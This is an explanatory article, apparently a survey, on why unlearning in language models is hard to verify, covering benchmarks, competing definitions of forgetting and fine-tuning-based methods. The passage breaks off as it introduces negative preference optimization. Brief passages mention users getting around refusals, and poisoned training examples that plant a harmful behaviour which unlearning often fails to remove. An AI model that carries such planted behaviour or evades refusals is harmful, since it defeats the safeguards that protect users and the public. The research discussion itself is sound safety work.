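# Why unlearning in language models is hard to verify: its relation to fine-tuning and knowledge editing

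## What unlearning is and how it is usually tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The idea is older than chatbots, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces it to privacy regulation and the wish to remove single records from much smaller models. Engineers can often get a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to stop giving an answer, but it is much harder to show that the model no longer contains the information.

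### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The open models used in most unlearning research have roughly one to eight billion weights. The function takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a sentence, a program picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and runs the function again.

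Before training, the weights are random and the predictions useless. Training takes a passage of real text, lets the model predict each next word, and computes the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.7, a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves each weight a small distance the other way:

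$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

This is one step of gradient descent, where θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.00001 that sets the length of the step. Practical training programs refine this step, but the principle stays the same.

Pretraining repeats the step over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and produces a general model. Fine-tuning continues gradient training of that model on a small dataset. Both use the same formula and differ only in the starting weights and the text.

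Take an example that will return throughout. Someone fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about invented authors, one of whom is Ilse Maran, born in Trieste. Before fine-tuning, the model can only guess at Maran's birthplace. After a few passes through the data it answers "Trieste". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, did this on a larger scale with 200 invented authors. They computed the loss on the words of the answers only and went through the data five times. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B rose from 0.36 to 0.98. (The 0.36 probably reflects shared phrasing, since a wrong answer can still repeat much of the question.)

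### Why nobody can simply delete the fact

Each gradient step on the sentence about Trieste slightly changed a great many of the fine-tuned model's weights, and the steps for the other authors changed the same weights before and after. The model therefore has no single entry for the birthplace that someone could delete, as an administrator could delete a row in a database. What a model learns from data also need not resemble the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. The model might be unable to reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them.

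The entanglement becomes visible when researchers try to undo the training. When Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn 5% of their invented authors, its answers about the remaining ones also became much worse. Answers on less closely related subjects suffered less, with a smaller decline for real authors and hardly any for general world facts.

A simple way to remove the influence of unwanted text is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This works because the new model is never trained on the text. Lizzo and Heck call it computationally infeasible in most cases for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and developers would have to retrain again for later requests. Earlier researchers reduced the computation by splitting the data into portions and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them.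 But this takes far more storage, and developers have to plan for it before training begins, so it doesn't help with a large model that already exists.

People want information removed from models for three main reasons. One is privacy: Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, lets individuals request the erasure of their personal data. Another is copyright, for which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The third is hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such help, but users find ways around refusals, and Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge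 could not reveal it.

The *forget set* contains the training examples, or examples of the facts, that the model should forget. Here, it is the question about Maran's birthplace and its answer. The *retain set* is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, which here includes the other authors and the rest of Maran's biography. The *original model* is the model before unlearning, and the *unlearned model* is the result of applying an unlearning method to it. Success is judged against the *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch without the forget set.

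The retrained model still produces an answer when asked about Maran, perhaps an Italian or Austrian city suggested by the name, and the answer is occasionally right. An unlearned model that never produces the word "Trieste" therefore also differs from the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model, but most of the literature uses it far more loosely.

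### TOFU and the forget quality score

Researchers compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with fixed scoring rules. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used, and *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds them still dominant.

The Maran example imitates TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year and parents' professions for each of 200 fictitious authors, then had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each one, 4,000 pairs in all. A model fine-tuned on all the pairs serves as the original. The task is then to make it forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%), which is a broader request than forgetting a single birthplace.

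Because the authors are invented, no pretrained model has been trained on text about them. Maini and colleagues can therefore make a reference model by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the retain set only, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. They acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic, because the model learns its facts in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a real deletion request will often concern something from pretraining.

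To compare the unlearned model with this reference they use the truth ratio. For each question q in the forget set they take a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same style, and compute

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\text{false}_i \mid q)^{1/|\text{false}_i|}}{P(\text{true} \mid q)^{1/|\text{true}|}}$$

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and the bars give its length in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The paraphrase is there because training may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. With made-up numbers: if the original model gives "Maran's birthplace is Trieste" a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the false cities 0.12 on average, R is 0.2, and the model clearly favours the truth. A model that has never heard of Maran might give 0.3 to both, so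 that R is 1. An unlearning method that drives Trieste far below the other cities might produce an R of 5, and that also betrays that Trieste was once special.

Computing one ratio per question for the unlearned model and for the reference gives two lists, which Maini and colleagues compare with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Each list has a curve showing the share of its ratios that lies below any given value, and the test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. The test detects a difference between the unlearned model and the reference when the p-value is below the customary threshold of 0.05, and none when it is near 1. Before any unlearning of the 10% set, the original model's p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

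A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions. Under the formula that Maini and colleagues give, a gap must exceed roughly 0.10 to be detected at the 0.05 threshold in the 10% task, which has 400 questions, and 0.30 in the 1% task, which has 40. With a single question, such as Maran's birthplace, no gap could be large enough, so the score cannot show whether a model has forgotten one fact.

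TOFU acknowledges another weakness in the score. A model that produces gibberish gives true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can look like those of the reference model. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, which combines nine measurements taken on the retain set and on questions about real authors and world facts. Model utility is a harmonic mean, so it falls close to zero if any one of the nine does.

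All four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU in January 2024 did badly. On the 1% task, none crossed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, even though the test is lenient with only 40 questions. On the larger tasks, the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable. High scores on TOFU are no longer rare. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task, and *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly saturated forgetting on the 5% task while preserving utility.

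### WMDP and MUSE

Li and colleagues created WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, they chose knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on WMDP falls towards 25%, the level of random guessing, while scores on general tests stay about the same. Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text but not on harmless text. RMU lowered WMDP scores and preserved most of the model's general ability.

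WMDP has no retrained model to compare with. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, the test model, Zephyr-7B, gets its ability to answer the questions from its general training, including pretraining; nobody fine-tuned it on the hazardous material. Building a proper reference model would require finding every relevant document in an enormous corpus and pretraining again without them. So researchers can show that accuracy fell, but not what a model trained without the data would have scored. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. That seems right, and suppression may be the more relevant quantity for someone concerned only with what a chatbot will tell an attacker.

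MUSE (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented biographies, drawing on BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. The researchers took 7-billion-parameter base models that had not seen the material. Much as in TOFU, they fine-tuned one copy on the forget and retain sets together to serve as the original, and another on the retain set alone to serve as the reference. They then judged unlearning by six criteria. Three concern the owner of the data: the model should not continue a passage word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was ever in the training data. The other three concern the company running the model: the model should remain useful, handle large forget sets, and keep working through successive unlearning requests.

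The check for traces of the training data works by membership inference. An unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model trained on it. Shi and colleagues measure how well this signal separates the forget set from similar articles that no model saw (as an AUC, where 0.5 is coin-flipping) and compare the result with the reference:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

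The ideal value is zero. A large negative value means the method unlearned too little, and a large positive value means it unlearned too much, leaving the loss on the forget set so abnormally high that the text stands out again.

The question-answering results on the news articles show why a reference matters. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, the original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forget set, and the retrained one, which had never seen those articles, still scored 33.1. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, lowered the score to 0.0. It also lowered the score on the retain set from 55.2 to 0.0, so the model had stopped answering anything, though its forget-set score alone would look like perfect forgetting. Of the eight methods that Shi and colleagues tried in 2024, only one avoided severe privacy leakage. *EvoMU* has since cut the leakage on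 the news articles substantially while matching the best utility among its rivals.

### What a good score leaves open

The method that scored a near-perfect 0.99 on TOFU leaves the original model's weights unchanged. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, its developers train a helper model to remember the forget set, then subtract the helper's output scores from those of the original model, word by word. Anyone who switches off the helper has the original model back, including every fact about the authors in the forget set. The forget quality score correctly shows that the combined output resembled that of a model that had never read about those authors, but it doesn't measure what the weights contain.

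Dorna and colleagues tested the scores themselves on a model of about one billion parameters. They trained 30 models with the forget set's facts and 30 without, and the truth ratio separated the two groups very well (0.95, where 1 is perfect). They then briefly retrained models that had passed as unlearned on the forget set. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 on this test, where 1 would mean that unlearned models regain the answers no faster than a model that never had them. The truth ratio is therefore much less dependable for unlearned models, which it was meant to evaluate, than for models that have not been through unlearning.

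Yu and colleagues argue more generally that one question and one answer cannot distinguish a model that has lost a secret from one that withholds it. This criticism is slightly unfair to TOFU, whose truth ratio uses the probabilities behind the reply; on the 1% task, the method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" failed along with the rest. But the criticism applies fully to several later papers that, Yoon and colleagues found, use TOFU's questions, leave out the reference model, and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

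Suppose someone applies an unlearning method to the model in the example, which used to answer "Trieste" when asked where Ilse Maran was born. It now answers the same question with "I don't know" or "Lyon". What does this change show?

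## Three things that "forgotten" can mean

The switch from "Trieste" to "Lyon" shows that the model has stopped giving one answer to one question. Whether that counts as forgetting depends on the standard, and researchers use at least three. The unlearned model may be equivalent to one trained without the data, its weights may contain no information about the answer, or it may fail to give the answer when asked. A model trained from scratch without Maran's biography would usually meet all three standards, which is probably why researchers so easily switch between them in their papers. Methods that use less compute than retraining are not guaranteed to meet all three.

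### Equivalence to retraining

Training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two models trained on the same data end up with different weights. An unlearned model therefore can't be expected to equal one particular retrained model, and the usual definition compares the whole range of models that unlearning and retraining can produce. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take it from earlier work on deletion. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. For every set R of possible weights, both of these must hold:

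$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in R]+\delta$$

Unlearning must produce any given kind of model about as often as retraining does. The factor e^ε, slightly above 1 when ε is small, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, and δ is a small extra allowance. As a made-up example, suppose that R is the set of all weight settings with which the model answers "Trieste" when asked about Maran, and that retraining without her biography gives such a model in 2% of runs, by lucky guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning must then give such a model in roughly 1.7% to 2.3% of runs. A method therefore violates the definition if its models always answer "Trieste" or never do.

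If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities. Yoon and colleagues call this exact unlearning and think it can rarely be achieved for large models. They also accept looser versions that compare only the models' behaviour on some range of prompts, as long as the comparison is still with a model retrained without the forget set.

The definition applies to a procedure, so a single unlearned model can't meet or fail it. Whether an outsider could confirm anything from the finished weights is a further problem. The definition also requires removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the retrained model gets a forget-set example right by generalising from other data, the unlearned model should too.

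### Removal of the information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from the weights. Their example is the question whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948. Imagine a world in which it was 1949 and all the training documents gave that year, and suppose that a developer there trained a model and applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the information, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those in the actual world. They may differ by chance, since training is random, but not because of the year. In symbols,

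$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where Y is the answer, treated as a random variable, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. Weights from which someone could always recover the year carry that whole bit. If the best possible analysis of the weights gives the right year three times out of four, they still carry at least 0.19 bits. At zero, no analysis does better than a coin toss.

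Deeb and Roger restrict the formula to answers that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out most dates for the WHO, and the name Ilse Maran makes an Italian birthplace more likely than a Japanese one. Weights with this knowledge contain information about the answer even if no training document stated it. For Maran, a usable question would have to be narrower, perhaps whether she was born in Trieste or in nearby Gorizia.

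When an unguessable fact occurs only in the forget set, retraining without that set guarantees that the weights contain no information about the fact, because they never depended on it. But a model can lack that information and still differ from a retrained model. Setting every weight to zero, for example, removes the information about the WHO along with everything else, and the result is nothing like a retrained model. A less extreme example is a model that replies "I don't know" to all questions about Maran while answering questions about every other author. Its weights might contain nothing about her birthplace, but its answers would still reveal that she was in the training data.

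Computing the mutual information directly would take many training runs in both imagined worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

### Failure to answer

Output failure is much easier to test. For a list Q of questions q with their correct answers a, it requires

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q} s\big(f(q),\,a\big)\;\le\; t$$

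where f(q) is the model's reply, s scores its agreement with the correct answer (1 or 0, or a degree of word overlap), and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, describe a criterion of this kind and explain what would make it strict. The list would have to cover everything that anyone could infer from the forget set, and they consider writing such a list as hard as unlearning itself. Real lists are short. If the only question on the list concerns Maran's birthplace, "Lyon" passes.

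Papers often define success in one way and measure it in another. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) begins with a version of the retraining standard, in which the unlearned model should be as uncertain about an answer as a model trained without the fact. It then measures success by refusal, arguing that a modern chatbot declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. But a chatbot can refuse for other reasons, and a model that lacks a fact may well guess instead of refusing.

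A recent example is *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), which defines unlearning as an approximation to retraining without a subset of the training data, but then takes the forget set to be the model's knowledge about certain entities. Knowledge about an entity isn't a subset of the training data, so retraining without it would first require deciding which documents to leave out.

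### Where the standards disagree

The information in a forget set is often available elsewhere in the training data. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this problem. It consists of five documents, written in different styles, about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more of its own. One document is the forget set. On questions about the twelve professors who appear only there, the original model (based on Llama-3-8B) scored 83.8 out of 100 for word overlap, and the model retrained without the document scored 5.2. On questions about the sixty shared professors, the scores were 98.6 and 98.3. Anyone who judged forgetting by questions about the whole document would conclude that retraining had mostly failed.

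The nine unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tested left too much knowledge about the twelve professors and removed too much about the shared professors. Scores on the twelve stayed between 24 and 55, far above those of the retrained model, while scores on the shared professors fell to between 34 and 74. These figures depend partly on when the researchers stopped each run, which was once the score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70. Longer runs might have erased more but also damaged more of the knowledge the model should keep.

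The same thing happens outside invented biographies. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey because the data include people's own photographs of him. The paper also describes a privacy case in which a developer retrains a model without any of one person's records, but the data still include many similar people. When a user types in the person's address and demographic details, the model still infers the person's health condition.

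Pretraining can supply the missing information too. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) looks for internal features associated with a class of inputs, then tests whether steering the model with those features restores a supposedly forgotten class. Restoration was high even for models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because retraining had left the features from pretraining in place. The paper treats this as a risk that tests of outputs overlook. By the retraining standard, it is a failure only if the forget set was meant to include the pretraining data as well.

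A model that answers every question with an apology shows the opposite problem. It would score close to zero on MUSE's questions about the forgotten news articles, and would therefore beat the retrained model on a ranking where lower is better, even if its weights had hardly changed. The retrained model scored well above zero, although Shi and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to write questions that common knowledge alone could not answer. Some of this score presumably reflects partial word overlap, and some reflects inference from related articles.

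The model that got better at mathematics from unauthorised worked solutions gained what Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability, one that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples. Suppose the developer must withdraw the solutions, and the original model solves 60% of new problems while a model retrained without the solutions solves 45%. An unlearned model should then also solve about 45%, and a method that forgets the solutions but keeps the score at 60% has not unlearned them. If the retrained model also reaches 60%, the ability should stay. Output failure on the withdrawn problems can't distinguish these cases. The mutual-information formula doesn't readily apply to a general skill, because it needs a definite answer Y.

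This consequence is uncomfortable, because a developer will want the model to forget the solutions but keep the skill. Yoon and colleagues accept it, and recommend testing for derived capabilities on problems outside the forget set. They also point to experiments in which a few poisoned examples planted in the data give a model a harmful behaviour that goes well beyond those examples. When the poisoned examples were used as the forget set, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

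A fact can also follow from others that the model keeps. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family. Someone wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it still has the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. (In real families Wyatt might be a stepchild, but their rules treat the inference as valid.) They therefore require what they call deep unlearning:

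$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U_k,\,\mathcal{R})$$

Here k is the target fact, K is the set of facts the model had, U_k is the set of facts the method removed, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules 𝓡. To satisfy the condition, the method must also remove the fact about the marriage or the fact about the fatherhood.

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. The methods could remove the target fact without much damage, but for deep unlearning they either left too many supporting facts in place or removed more than 20% of unrelated facts. Results were better on larger models.

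The retraining standard, by contrast, allows this inference. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Camila's child, a retrained model still has both premises from which the fact follows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises TOFU and MUSE for not checking whether related knowledge can reconstruct the target. That criticism is fair if the aim is to make the fact impossible to infer, but someone then has to choose which premises to remove, and the training data don't determine that choice. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the inference.

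### Untraining examples and unlearning what they represent

Triantafillou and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the forget set. Its examples may be the exact data to remove, as when a user asks a company to delete that user's data, or they may only illustrate what should be removed, as when a developer collects some texts about biological weapons and wants the model to lose its knowledge of the whole subject. The researchers propose using *untraining* for removing the influence of the given examples and reserving *unlearning* for removing the behaviour or concept behind them. The distinction mirrors an older one between training, which reduces the error on a finite dataset, and learning, which carries over to new cases.

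Untraining has the (ε, δ) definition. For unlearning, they let F_full be the complete set of training examples that capture the unwanted behaviour, of which the forget set F is a representative part. The unlearning method receives only F, but its result must be indistinguishable from

$$A(D\setminus F_{\text{full}})$$

This is still equivalence to retraining, but with more data left out. For Maran's birthplace, F might be one question and its answer, while F_full would also contain an interview in which she remembers her childhood in Trieste. After untraining on the single question, the model may still know the birthplace from the interview, but after unlearning it must not, and the method has to remove that knowledge without seeing the interview.

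Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and one star. Many other circles remain in the data, so a model retrained without the forget set still classifies the forgotten circles correctly, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. Unlearning "being a circle or a star" would instead make the model misclassify all circles and stars.

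A memorisation score shows when untraining changes anything. For an example x with the correct output y, it is

$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x\})}[f(x)=y]$$

or the chance that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus the chance without it. If the question about Maran comes out right 98% of the time with the example and 2% without, its score is 0.96, and untraining has a lot to undo. For one of a thousand sentences naming the capital of France the score is about zero. If its influence on other examples is equally small, the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model alone. A request to unlearn the capital of France would require a large change.

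The distinction affects which tests are appropriate. Membership inference suits a privacy request, but a model could pass that test on every text in a forget set about weapons and still have knowledge about weapons from other texts. Unlearning methods can fail for the same reason. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data. In these experiments, algorithms designed for cases where all the corrupted examples are known failed catastrophically when only some were known.

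Jia and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between data-level and knowledge-level unlearning. To test existing measures of forgetting, they generated sentences to which a model assigns a higher probability after fine-tuning on the forget set, but whose internal representations are far from those of the forget set. They then compared the scores on these sentences with the scores on the forget set, using seven measures and 18 unlearned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores differed substantially in 61.1% of cases, and the generated sentences mostly looked less forgotten.

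That is good evidence that the measures depend on which text the tester chooses, but weaker evidence that unlearning failed, because without a retrained model for comparison we can't tell how probable the derived sentences would have been anyway. The same caution applies to their expectation that a model that has unlearned a novel should do worse on its fan fiction. If the fan fiction stays in the training data, a model retrained without the novel will still be good at it.

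Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has limits. It is usually impossible to list everything in F_full, and a partial forget set doesn't determine which concept it represents. A set of two circles and a star might represent "circles and stars" or "shapes in general". Some capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, arise from so many kinds of examples that no natural subset of the data corresponds to them.

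They also answer two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that it is unclear whether these labels describe a method's input or its outcome, since deleting the same few examples can have no effect or remove an entire concept. The second is that each paper need only state its own problem clearly. They reply that shared definitions would make results easier to compare.

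### Reserving the word

Yoon and colleagues want "machine unlearning" to mean only making a model equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Other methods would then need other names. Lowering the probability of "Trieste" would be suppression. Disrupting the model's internal activity on a subject, as RMU does, would be obfuscation. Teaching the model to answer "Lyon" would be editing, and teaching it to answer "I don't know" would be refusal. Filters around an unchanged model would be interventions at the time of use.

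Their main reason is that most other requests to forget depend on a policy that someone has to choose, and reasonable people will choose differently. "Forget Stephen King" might refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. With a list of training examples and a retrained model, the target is fixed.

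Hardly anyone can retrain a large model, but Yoon and colleagues argue that this difficulty does not change what a claim means. Researchers could use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint before the data entered training, or make a more modest claim. This argument is sound, but it implies, as they seem to accept, that most work on hazardous knowledge should not be called unlearning, because no such reference exists for it.

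Others doubt that anyone wants the retrained model, which may invent a birthplace for Maran or give the right one because another document mentions it. Yoon and colleagues agree that a company may prefer a model that reliably declines to answer, but they say this is a separate goal that deserves its own name and test. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and a matching baseline.

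The two 2026 proposals define "unlearning" in conflicting ways. Yoon and colleagues use the word for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They also don't count the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning, while Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a leading example. Neither usage is likely to become standard soon. Naming the reference model, or stating that there is none, is more informative than using either term.

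Benchmarks can be sorted this way regardless of how they are labeled. The table includes RWKU, which tests whether a model still gives facts about 200 famous people, and EDU-RELAT, Wu and colleagues' family dataset.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Truth ratios, compared with those of a retrained model | Equivalence to retraining, on one statistic |
| MUSE (privacy leakage) | Signs of membership in the training data, compared with a retrained model | Equivalence to retraining, on one statistic |
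| MUSE (verbatim text and questions) | Word overlap with the forgotten text or answers | Output failure |
| WMDP | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Output failure |
| RWKU | Mainly replies to direct and adversarial questions, with no retrained model | Output failure |
| DUSK | Replies and signs of membership, reported beside those of a retrained model | Equivalence to retraining, on several statistics |
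| EDU-RELAT | Replies about the target fact and the facts that imply it | Output failure, extended to supporting facts |

The classification of MUSE follows Yoon and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues publish the retrained model's scores on the questions, so a reader can compare them with the unlearned model's. None of these benchmarks measures whether the weights still contain information about the answer.

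### When controlling the output is enough

Some purposes don't require the weights to change. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on links that appear when someone searches Google for a person's name. It held that Google should remove such links from the versions of its search engine for the member states, and take measures that prevent access to them or "at the very least, seriously discourage" it. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. They think that interested parties often care mainly about outputs, and that courts and regulators may accept reasonable efforts with imperfect results.

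Removing data from the training set may not stop a model from producing unwanted outputs. The model can combine harmless chemistry facts into a dangerous recipe, or use information that the user supplies in the prompt. A filter can catch some of this, but it has to be able to recognise what it blocks, so a system that reliably refuses to draw Spiderman still contains information about Spiderman.

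Controlling a model's output does not address the complaint of someone whose data a company used without consent. Bogen and colleagues suggest that removing the person's data from the training data might be enough in such a case, even if the model can still infer things about them from data the company was authorised to use.

Ren and colleagues divide the cases by purpose, saying that data protection law may demand removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression. For hazardous knowledge, it also matters who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its filters on and watch for attempts to get around them. Open models come without such filters, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and anyone who downloads one can train it further. Suppression may therefore be safe enough for a model behind a company's interface but not for one whose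 weights are published.

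## Unlearning as fine-tuning with a different objective

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights by fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues even used the same optimiser, batch size and number of passes through the data to teach Llama-2-7B their invented authors and to make it forget some of them. What changed was the loss, which in most methods has the form

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

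Here L_forget depends on the forget set, L_retain on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest choice is to reverse the sign of the training loss. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the question x, ordinary training lowers −log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent raises it for the examples in the forget set F, or equivalently minimises

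$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the examples. Each step makes "Trieste" a less likely answer to the question about Ilse Maran. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this was enough to make language models forget chosen passages, with little or no general damage to the larger ones.

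Gradient ascent only roughly runs training backwards, though people often describe it that way. The original training steps on Maran's biography took place at many different settings of the weights, mixed with steps on other authors. Gradient ascent starts from the final weights and follows the gradient there, so it doesn't retrace those steps.

It also has no natural place to stop. Suppose we treat every answer other than "Trieste" as a single alternative, and let z be the log odds of "Trieste". The probability of "Trieste" is then p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. With a step size of 1 applied directly to z, ordinary training raises z by 1 − p at each step. These increases shrink as the model improves, reaching 0.02 at p = 0.98.

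Gradient ascent lowers z by the same amount, so its steps grow as the answer becomes less likely. They are 0.02 at the start, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.99 when p is 0.01. After that, every step lowers z by almost 1. At z = −23 the probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, and 23 steps later it is about 10⁻²⁰. The model stopped answering "Trieste" long before this, but gradient ascent keeps lowering z because the loss has no upper limit.

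In a real model, z depends on weights that also affect other answers, so each unnecessary step can change those answers too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on TOFU's 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Stopping at the peak would help, but they found no pattern in its timing.

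### Adding the retain set

Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set R:

$$L_{\text{diff}}(\theta)=-L(F,\theta)+L(R,\theta)$$

where L is the ordinary training loss. To keep the amount of computation in proportion to the forget set, Maini and colleagues drew one random retain example for each forget example. A variant replaces the second term with a penalty on any difference between the current and the original model's next-word probabilities on the retain set.

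The retain term limits the damage, but the forget term still has no lower bound. The two terms also conflict. In Maini and colleagues' runs with gradient difference, the model's utility dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then utility recovered and some of the forgetting wore off.

A less obvious problem is that the combined loss is not lowest at the retrained model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, put a factor ρ in front of the ascent term and solve the case of linear regression exactly. With ρ = 0, only the retain set counts and the minimum is the retrained model. With any larger ρ, the minimum lies somewhere else. For a single forgotten example, their formula reduces to

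$$\text{error of the unlearned model}=\frac{\text{error of the retrained model}}{1-a}$$

where both errors are on the forgotten example, and a is ρ multiplied by a measure of how distinctive that example is compared with the retained data. If a is 0.5, the unlearned model is twice as wrong about the example as a model that never saw it. If a is 0.9, it is ten times as wrong, and from 1 upwards there is no minimum.

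Setting ρ to zero doesn't solve the problem for a language model. The regression has only one minimum, so descent on the retain set has to end there. A large network has many minima, and the original model is already at or near one because it performed well on the retain set from the start. Further training on the other authors would leave the model about as likely to produce "Trieste" as before.

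### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues wanted an ascent that slows down by itself. They started from direct preference optimization, a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, which makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forgotten answer as rejected and has no preferred one. The loss is

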